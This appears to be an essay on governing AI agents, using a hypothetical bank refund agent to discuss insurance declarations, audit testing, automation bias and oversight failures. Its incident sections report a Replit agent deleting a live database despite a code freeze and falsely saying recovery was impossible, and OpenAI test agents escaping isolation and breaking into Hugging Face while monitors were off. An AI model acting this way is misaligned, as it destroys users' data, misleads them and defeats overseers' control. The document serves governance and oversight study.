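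Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* reports that many underwriters fill such gaps with extra questions before the official forms cover them. The owner of one UK law firm told the Law Society Gazette that the renewal form had a startling number of questions about AI, and said, "I'm not sure I had all the right answers."

Good answers may not save a firm any money, as there is little public evidence that documentation lowers premiums. Francis-Pike and colleagues predict that firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms, but give no figures. Molyneux, in *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form*, makes a similar prediction on behalf of a company that sells auditable AI to conveyancers, but warns that no honest technologist should promise an automatic cut. Discounts are probably not common yet. Insurance Post's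 *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure* reports RSA's UK head of professional indemnity as saying that insurers are carrying generative AI risk they haven't priced, and an insurer that charges nothing extra for AI has no surcharge to reduce.

The better reason to establish who decides what is that the firm will have to tell its insurer, and it can lose the whole policy if its answer is wrong.

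### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Travelers asked whether ICS required multi-factor authentication, in which a user needs something besides a password to log in, and ICS answered yes. Its president signed the application and a separate statement about the authentication, and the person responsible for network security also signed.

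The policy, worth $1 million according to Reed Smith (2022), began on 4 April. In May, criminals broke into ICS's servers and installed ransomware. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated and concluded that multi-factor authentication protected only the company's firewall. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy, saying it would never have issued the policy if it had known this.

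The two sides soon settled. Insurance Journal reported that in late August they agreed the policy was void from the beginning, so ICS had no cover for the ransomware attack or any other claim, past or future. Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the answer was false or who at ICS knew.

ICS might have lost even if everybody there had been honest. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* explains that Illinois law lets an insurer void a policy if the applicant meant to deceive it, or if a false answer materially affected the risk it accepted. Under the second test, it would not help that the president sincerely believed the authentication covered the servers. ICS had a control, and a senior person had signed a statement of what it covered, but according to Travelers that statement was false.

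### Declaring a review that doesn't happen

Suppose the refund bank applies for professional liability insurance and declares that a clerk reviews every refusal before the customer hears about it. The bank planned to work this way, but the queue grew too long, so an engineer set the system to send any refusal that had waited an hour. Clerks now open only one in five. A year later, a group of wrongly refused customers claims £500,000.

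UK law gives the insurer a wider range of responses than Travelers sought. A business must make a "fair presentation" of its risks before it buys insurance. If it doesn't, the insurer may be able to void the policy, impose different terms or reduce what it pays, according to Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form*. The form requires law firms to name the "Responsible Individuals" whose knowledge counts.

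Under the Insurance Act 2015, the outcome depends on why the statement was wrong and what the insurer would have done if it had been accurate. If the bank knew that clerks skipped most refusals, or didn't care whether its answer was true, the insurer can void the policy, refuse the whole £500,000 and keep the premium. If the mistake was innocent or careless, but the insurer would have declined the business, it can still void the policy but must return the premium. If the insurer would have responded to such a mistake's correction by charging £100,000 instead of £80,000, it can pay 80% of the claim, leaving the bank £100,000 short.

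The head of customer service can't protect the bank by not knowing about the engineer's change. The duty covers what the applicant ought to know, including what a reasonable search would have revealed, and the figures on unopened refusals were in the bank's own system. Her ignorance might help her with a regulator, but the bank could lose its insurance because of it. This partly answers the worry that managers are safer when they know less.

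If the clerks were reviewing every refusal when the bank signed, and stopped in June, the declaration was true and the insurer usually can't object to it. But the policy may require the review to continue. Insurers call such a promise a warranty. Breaking it can suspend cover until the bank fixes the breach, though generally not for losses that the breach could not have made more likely. Chubb advises buyers to ask whether the controls an underwriter expects will be warranties. Law360 recommends dating every answer about AI and agreeing when the firm has to update it.

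The case is harder if a clerk opens every refusal and approves it in three seconds. The bank could say that a human reviews each decision, and the log would support that. But if the underwriter had asked whether a human verifies accuracy, the same log would be evidence against the bank.

The bank could instead declare that nobody reviews individual refusals, that it tests the agent on 200 old requests before each update, and that the head of customer service answers for the results. The insurer might charge more for that or exclude the agent from the policy. But the bank would find out before 210 bereaved customers had hired a lawyer, while it could still change the agent or look for another insurer.

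## What auditors can and cannot test

An insurer often learns only after a claim whether a customer described its controls accurately. Auditors try to find out earlier by testing the controls. The refund bank might deal with three kinds of auditor. Internal auditors work for the bank but report to the board's audit committee instead of the managers they check. External auditors examine the bank's accounts, and certification auditors compare its procedures with a published standard.

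Auditors test whether a control would address the risk if it worked as intended (design effectiveness) and whether it worked in practice over a period (operating effectiveness). *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually provide. The standard covers controls over financial reporting, but the same tests work on the refund agent.

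| Test, weakest first | Daily spending cap | Manager's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the engineer how the cap works | Ask the manager how she decides |
| Observation | Watch the system reject a payment | Watch her work through some requests |
| Inspection | Read the setting and the records of changes to it | Read the log of what she opened, asked and refused |
| Re-performance | Run test payments just below and just above the cap | Decide the same requests again from scratch |

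Under the standard, an auditor can't conclude that a control works just by asking people about it.

### Testing the daily cap

The auditor starts with the risk that a fault or a fraud makes the agent pay out more in a day than the bank is willing to lose. The control is the £30,000 daily cap. The payments engineer owns the control, and the head of customer service is accountable for the figure.

The auditor tests the design by asking whether the cap would limit losses if the software worked perfectly. Suppose the running total resets at midnight. Honest refunds use £20,000 of the £30,000 cap on an ordinary day, so a thief could take the remaining £10,000 just before midnight and another £30,000 just after. The bank would lose £40,000 in a few minutes without breaching the cap. The engineer could fix this by totalling refunds over the previous 24 hours instead.

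Testing whether the £30,000 daily cap works is fairly easy. In a copy of the payment system, the auditor brings the day's total to £29,900 and requests a £100 refund, which should go through. A further £1 refund should fail. Because the cap is ordinary, predictable code, a few such tests may be enough. A year without problems would be much weaker evidence, because the PCAOB doesn't let auditors infer that a control works from the absence of errors, and a day that totals £20,000 doesn't test the cap.

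These payments test the cap only as it is now. For the rest of the year, the auditor reads the records of changes to the code and to the £30,000 setting. If those records are reliable and show no changes, today's result holds for the whole year. The PCAOB also lets auditors rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control if they verify that the control hasn't changed and that the controls over program changes still work.

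Suppose the records show that an engineer doubled the cap to £60,000 one Friday after a billing error, without asking anyone, and restored it on Tuesday. The auditor reports this as an exception even if the bank lost nothing. The report should explain why one engineer could make the change alone, who will fix that, and by when. A control can still count as effective despite an occasional deviation, but this deviation suggests any engineer could raise the cap at any time.

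### Testing a manager's approval

The refund agent currently pays without approval. Suppose the bank adds an approval step for requests above £500, where the agent prepares the refund and a duty manager decides whether to pay it. She gets about 40 of these requests a month, or 480 a year. Her check is the control against the risk that the bank pays a large refund it doesn't owe. The refunds team leader owns the control, so he has to make sure someone trained is available to do the check.

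The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. If a duty manager can't see the account history, or needs permission to refuse a refund, the control's design has failed and there is little point in sampling her decisions.

If the design is sound, the auditor might pick 25 of the 480 files at random. If 10% of the year's approvals were faulty, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. If 5% were faulty, it would miss them about 27% of the time, and the auditor would need about 60 files to reduce that to 4%. A clean sample of 25 is decent evidence that fewer than 10% of approvals were faulty, but it can't support a much stronger claim.

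The auditor also has to decide what counts as an exception. Suppose all 25 files contain the duty manager's name, the time and the word "approved", but the log shows that she approved nine of them within ten seconds and without opening the account history. An auditor who looks only for an approval would report no exceptions, while one who looks for evidence that she considered the case would report nine. The PCAOB's staff warned auditors in 2013 that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

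The main difference from the cap is that the auditor can't inspect the duty manager's judgement directly. The software's settings and code determine what the cap does, so the auditor can examine those. To assess her judgement, the auditor has only the records of what she did, such as the documents she opened, the questions she sent to customers and the refunds she refused. If she refused 12 of 480 requests and queried another 30, that is evidence that she read some of them. If she approved all 480, the auditor can't tell from the approvals alone whether the agent's proposals were excellent or she wasn't checking them.

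Re-performance can help distinguish these. The auditor decides the 25 requests herself, ideally before seeing the duty manager's answers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that someone who reads a verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. But two sensible people can disagree about a customer's story, so a different answer isn't automatically an exception. Planting a few requests with a definite error, such as a fee the bank never charged, gives a clearer result.

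Walker and Fallon Smith, writing for the accountancy body ACCA, warn that some organisations document oversight that looks credible but fails completely in operation. They suggest that boards ask how many decisions an AI system makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review.

### Why auditors want a name

Both audits depend on someone at the bank with access to supply the change records for the cap and the log of what the duty manager opened. Someone also has to fix any exceptions the auditor finds. If the report assigns the midnight loophole to "the technology team", the loophole may still be there next year. Walker and Fallon Smith conclude that when several people claim shared accountability, nobody is accountable.

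More than one person may need to be named. At a bank, for example, a payments engineer can close a loophole, but only the head of customer service can decide whether to tolerate a possible £40,000 loss in the meantime. The auditor also needs to know who built and runs each control so that none of those people checks their own work.

Some of the agent's rules may have no owner. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "rule debt" for the burden that builds up when business rules move out of managed software and into an agent's instructions. Suppose the refund agent's instructions include a line about being generous to bereaved customers. If nobody knows who wrote the line, when it last changed or whether anyone tested it, the auditor has very little to examine. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common rule debt is, but a bank can easily check its own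 agents for it.

AI could let auditors examine all 480 approvals instead of 25. *Internal audit upskilling for critical AI capabilities*, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), reports that some audit teams have begun using agents for basic tests, including whether signatures and approvals are appropriate. In an IIA survey of 373 senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025, 19% said they used AI extensively in fieldwork and 39% occasionally.

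Like an AI monitor, though, an AI auditor could share the refund agent's blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the auditor's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted by someone else. If the auditor misses 30% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the auditor and the agent fail independently. Buying the auditor's model from another supplier may not prevent shared blind spots, since suppliers often train their models on overlapping data. Ghanem's argument concerns software security, but the bank could run the same test on refunds.

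### Sarbanes-Oxley and Provision 29

Some laws and codes require senior people to vouch for controls publicly. Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its periodic financial reports. Each states that the report is accurate as far as they know, that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them, and that they have told the auditors about significant weaknesses. A related section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it doesn't comply, with up to 20 years in prison if the false certification is wilful.

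Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor gives a separate opinion on them. The auditor's opinion goes further than rule 15c3-5, under which a US stockbroker reviews its own trading controls before its chief executive certifies them. Chief executives can't personally check hundreds of controls, so many ask the managers below them to sign internal certificates for their own areas.

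Sarbanes-Oxley covers only financial reporting, though. If the refund bank were listed in New York, it could receive a clean opinion on its controls while the agent was still wrongly turning away bereaved customers, because the £12,600 it refused them would hardly affect its accounts.

The UK Corporate Governance Code covers more kinds of control but requires less outside testing. Under Provision 29, which applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describe any that weren't. Material controls include operational and compliance controls, so the board could include a check on refusals if it considered the check material. The whole board makes the declaration, whereas a US chief executive certifies individually. According to PwC's *Provision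 29*, the Code applies to companies in two of the FCA's listing categories, and they must comply with its provisions or explain why they haven't.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, explains in its *Mythbuster* (2026) that the external auditor must read the board's declaration and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts or with anything the audit revealed, but doesn't have to test the material controls. Investors may assume that the auditor has tested them. The declaration also concerns a single date, so a board with a 31 December year end could declare a control effective if it failed in June but was working again by that date.

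### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's annex. It also reports that certification is voluntary and that certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Schellman, a certification body, lists the documents an organisation must have, including an AI policy signed by top management and an assignment of roles and responsibilities. Schellman's auditors usually start with the Statement of Applicability, in which the organisation justifies including or excluding each control.

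According to Cyberday's *Roles, responsibilities and authorities*, the clause on roles requires top management to assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. Each responsibility can go to an individual or a group. A bank could therefore satisfy the clause with a committee and still have nobody accountable for refunds.

A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a documented process for identifying and treating AI risks, and that an outside body has audited it. It does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same point about AI that controls physical machines, where the auditor assesses how the organisation manages its AI but doesn't certify that the deployed system is safe or secure.

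The certificate may not cover the system a customer cares about. *ISO 42001 FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, refers customers to the certificate for the list of services it covers. The refund bank could likewise certify its fraud-detection systems but not its refund agent. Anyone who relies on a certificate, including an insurer, should read its scope first. The quality of the auditor also matters. In 2025 ISO, the international standards body, published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that issue these certificates.

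### Model-risk guidance

Banks have their own tradition of checking models, which began with statistical tools such as credit scores. The main US guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. US banking regulators replaced it in April 2026, but many articles on AI governance still cite it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an announcement from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring, roles and suppliers' products. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

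The guidance also leaves out software that follows fixed rules. A US version of the refund agent would therefore fall outside it, and so would the spending cap and rule checks around the agent. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to work out the risks of AI agents for themselves. In April the regulators said they planned to ask for views on banks' use of AI, including agents.

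The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, tells UK banks to give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include AI, but the statement is aimed at banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so it may not cover a small bank. The senior manager is responsible for the bank's whole approach to models, which is a different job from being responsible for how one AI agent treats bereaved customers.

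### The Illinois audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train the most powerful models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help to someone building a biological weapon. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied with this part of the law.

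The Act sets only the topics the framework must cover, so each developer largely writes the standard that its auditor applies. A clean report would be good evidence that the developer kept its promises, but much weaker evidence that they were adequate. The required audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different section of the Act.

The auditor must also assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for implementation. An auditor could therefore criticise a developer whose safety officer has no power to delay a release. The Act also requires a named individual, the lead auditor, to sign the report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

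The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but they may also make it hard for the auditor to keep enough evidence to defend a finding later. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy.

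Under the Illinois law, skipping the audit could cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

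### What a clean audit can miss

A yearly audit suits a control that stays the same. If the auditor tests the refund agent in March and the supplier updates the model in June, the March results may no longer describe how the agent treats customers. The PCAOB considers relying on earlier tests especially effective for purchased software that is very unlikely to change, unlike a model that its supplier updates without notice. The bank can run its 200 old requests with known answers on every new version. The auditor can then check that the bank ran them each time, that someone read the results, and that a bad result stopped the update.

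A supplier may refuse to give a bank's auditor access. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor can use alternatives, such as a report by the supplier's auditor or tests of the bank's checks on the supplier's work. A report on the supplier's controls provides no evidence of operating effectiveness unless it includes tests of whether they operated. The report may also cover last year's version of the service or a different service. If restrictions stop an external auditor from doing the necessary work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

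Many internal audit teams are poorly prepared for this work. In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, a survey of internal audit leaders, only 28% were confident their teams could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% had no defined risk appetite or governance framework for AI. Optro sells audit software, so it benefits if these figures cause concern. But in the IIA's *North America Risk in Focus 2026*, 53% of respondents ranked digital disruption, including AI, among their organisation's five biggest risks. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* also reports that 18% of 373 internal auditors said their staff shrank in 2025, up from 11% the year before.

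Even a well-staffed team can pass a bad decision. Suppose the head of customer service decided before launch not to monitor refusals. The file contains a risk assessment that rates wrongful refusals as "low", meeting minutes, her signature and a review date. The auditor can confirm that she had the authority to decide and that the bank followed its own procedure. A good auditor would also ask what evidence supported the "low" rating, and might discover that nobody had tested the agent on bereaved customers. Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) similarly notes that an officer who rubber-stamps an AI's recommendation is still accountable for the decision but may be unable to defend it.

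If the head of customer service did have evidence, the auditor can do less. She might have known that the agent would wrongly refuse about ten bereaved customers a day, and decided that checking every refusal would cost too much. The auditor can test whether her figures were right and tell the board about the decision, but cannot determine from a sample of files how many wrongful refusals the bank should tolerate.

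## How human reviewers and automated safeguards fail

An auditor can establish that a duty manager opened a file or that software enforced a cap, but will find it harder to establish how many mistakes the manager or the software catches. People who want a human to approve an AI agent's actions assume that reviewers notice errors, while those who prefer automated safeguards assume that the safeguards are switched on and working. Researchers have tested the first assumption in many experiments, but most public evidence on the second comes from accidents.

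### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as when a clerk accepts the refund agent's recommendation to reject a widow's valid claim. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, such as when the agent marks five requests as suspicious and the clerk never looks at the sixth, which is the real fraud.

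In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the results. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

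These were professionals doing familiar work, and even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. But 27 people is a small sample, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. It's hard to tell whether that error rate made readers more or less likely to accept bad advice. Readers who noticed many bad suggestions may have become more careful, in which case they would be more likely to miss the rare mistakes of a better system.

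The bias may also apply to advice from people. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. A clerk who checks a junior colleague's recommendations could therefore have much the same problem as one who checks an agent's.

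Other experiments have found much lower rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%.

Those percentages count only people who gave an answer and then abandoned it. This is a stricter test than counting every wrong answer, because it leaves out mistakes people would have made anyway. Answering first probably also made them less likely to follow the AI. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on an AI when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A clerk who sees "refuse" at the top of her screen before she reads the customer's message doesn't have that protection.

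The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them problems they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check properly.

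The radiologists show that expertise is not complete protection, but the survey's explanation is still good. It isn't very reassuring for the bank, because a clerk who approves £60 refunds all day may have more in common with the online workers than with a doctor reading a scan.

### Workload and explanations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the bank's clerks can approve a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, they will probably reject too few, though the bank could fix this quickly.

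Giving clerks more time might not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes conflicting results in earlier research on whether time pressure increases automation bias. The effect may depend on the task. People also show the bias when they have only one task, and one possible cause is that the machine's output is hard to verify.

*Trusting the Tool* reports that having an AI explain its answer can make over-reliance worse, but that it reduces over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose the agent recommends a refusal because the bank never charged the fee. The clerk can check the account in ten seconds. If the agent instead gives three fluent sentences about why a customer's story is inconsistent, she would have to work through the whole case to check them, and they may just persuade her.

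The bank could also have the agent withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach on hospital clinicians. Withholding recommendations reduced the damage from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition the patient has. Perhaps the clinicians took the lack of a recommendation as reassurance. Whatever the reason, a person who receives a case without a recommendation doesn't necessarily treat it as she would without AI.

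Sending people only the difficult cases also deprives them of practice. Li and colleagues recall that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work people practise on and leave them the hardest exceptions. The bank's clerks used to handle 10,000 requests a month, but a duty manager who sees 40 will slowly lose her sense of what an ordinary request looks like.

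### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that the health insurer Cigna used a system named PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to review some claims. PxDx compared each bill with Cigna's list of tests and the diagnoses that justified them. When a bill didn't match the list, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a doctor who used to work there said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

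According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

According to ProPublica, these doctors had no evidence to weigh. Automation bias therefore doesn't explain their denials, because a biased reviewer has the evidence but gives it too little weight. One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so few would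 get that far.

Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple code-matching software with no algorithms or AI, and said it applied to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the process paid 94% of the claims automatically and denied nobody care, because patients had already been treated. Cigna said that doctors could resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and that its medical directors do review the claims whose codes don't match.

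The 94% figure isn't relevant to the complaint, which is about the other 6%. But ProPublica didn't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a well-made list could easily be right about most mismatches. Cigna might have had a reasonable case if it had told patients that software applied the list, but its plans promised them a doctor's decision.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they used the algorithm to deny the claims. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading of the plans. The judge found that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a medical director merely "pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds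 on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

A court at that stage assumes that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true, so the ruling did not find that Cigna had done any of it. The judge also dismissed part of the case. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that it had not used PxDx on their claims. In its formal answer to the remaining allegations, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

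When the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The patients planned to ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone affected, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. The patients sued the company, though the doctors who signed the letters might have become a moral crumple zone.

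### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

The freeze was the limit that failed. It existed only as an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to change the live database, and no software blocked it from doing so.

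Lemkin could stop the agent at any time, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. Separating test data from live data could have prevented it, and Replit controlled that separation. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly apologised, called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit would separate the two kinds of database automatically. Lemkin recovered his data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible.

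Li and colleagues use the case to argue that people should check an agent's work before irreversible actions, as well as at regular intervals during a long task. They also calculate how far apart the regular checks can be. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance that *L* steps are all right is at least *p* to the power *L*. With *p* at 95%, that is about 51% for 13 steps and 49% for 14, so someone who wanted at least even odds that the work since the last check was sound would check every 13 steps. But regular checks would have saved Lemkin's database only if one had happened to come just before the deletion.

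### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software so it knows which safeguards they need before release. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed them to do this.

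The isolation failed because the agents found flaws that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and raise an alarm, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although it is the company's own estimate and concerns monitors it has been able to improve since. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's setup and instructions.

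People also had several chances to stop the evaluations. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, fixed the faults it knew about and let the evaluations resume. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

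The agents broke into Hugging Face about a week later. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, more than three weeks after the June alert.

The on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the run in June and chose not to use it. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a useful change because staff now need a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop as they did in June. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone.

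OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review of the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the decisions in May and June, which matter most for judging the people involved. OpenAI's own account refers to "an internal team" and "leaders" without naming them.

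State officials have taken legal action against OpenAI. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to the company and named its chief executive in the headline. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

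A refund agent will not behave like this. OpenAI was testing models on their ability to attack software, with fewer safeguards than its customers get. But Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is not limited to one company. The more ordinary lesson, which also applies to the bank, is that a safeguard can work perfectly in one part of a company and do nothing in another where nobody has turned it on.

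### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Tired clerks miss occasional bad refunds, and different clerks miss different ones, but a broken rule check misses every bad refund of the kind it should catch until somebody repairs it. Suppose the refund bank receives ten duplicate requests a day. Clerks who miss one in five would pay two a day, or 730 a year. A working rule check would catch all ten, so the number it misses in a year depends on how long it stays broken.

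| Who or what looks for duplicates | Duplicates paid in a year |
|---|---|
| Clerks who miss one in five | 730 |
| Rule check, broken for 3 days | 30 |
| Rule check, broken for 73 days | 730 |
| Rule check, broken all year | 3,650 |

The rule check is better than the clerks unless a fault goes unnoticed for more than 73 days. This is a strong argument for using software on problems that ordinary code can recognise, provided that the control owner tests it every week or so. An organisation could easily tolerate the clerks' steady 730 but would struggle to eliminate it. The argument for software is weaker when the harm is fast or irreversible, because three days, or even three minutes, may be too long for a fault to go unnoticed. Knight Capital's faulty router, for example, did its damage in 45 minutes.

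Automation bias undermines this contrast because it leads reviewers to repeat the machine's errors. The inexperienced radiologists got about 80% of their ratings wrong when the advice was wrong, compared with about 20% when it was right. If a bank's clerks behaved the same way, they would let through about 80 of every 100 wrong recommendations from the agent, rather than the 20 or so the bank might expect from their error rate when the advice is right. If the agent's fault concerned bereaved customers, nearly all of the victims would be bereaved, so the bank would still have the software's kind of failure despite paying for human review.

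Adding more reviewers or monitors doesn't help if they all look at the same inadequate evidence. Li and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If a good case and a bad case leave identical records, any number of monitors that read only the record must give both cases the same verdict. Their example is a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The mistake came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media. Any reviewer could have found it by opening the judgment, but not by rereading the report.

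A clerk who sees only the agent's summary is in the same position as that monitor, and so were Cigna's doctors if they never opened a file. What a reviewer can see therefore seems to matter more than whether the reviewer is a person. A person with the account history and enough time for each case can catch problems that no rule anticipated. Without those, their approval adds little, and a simple rule check would probably do better.

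Oversight can also fail at the handover from automated safeguards to human reviewers. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, but the people who received the alert misjudged it. Too many false alarms make this worse because people stop using the warning system, a reaction that *Trusting the Tool* calls disuse. To estimate how reliable its alerts are, an organisation has to count how often people act on them correctly.

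### Studies that would settle more of it

None of these experiments compares reviewers with an automated safeguard on the same stream of work. The most useful study would do that inside a real firm. The refund bank could randomly send each request down one of three routes:

- a clerk who sees the agent's recommendation first;
- a clerk who must decide before she sees it; or
- an automated monitor with no clerk.

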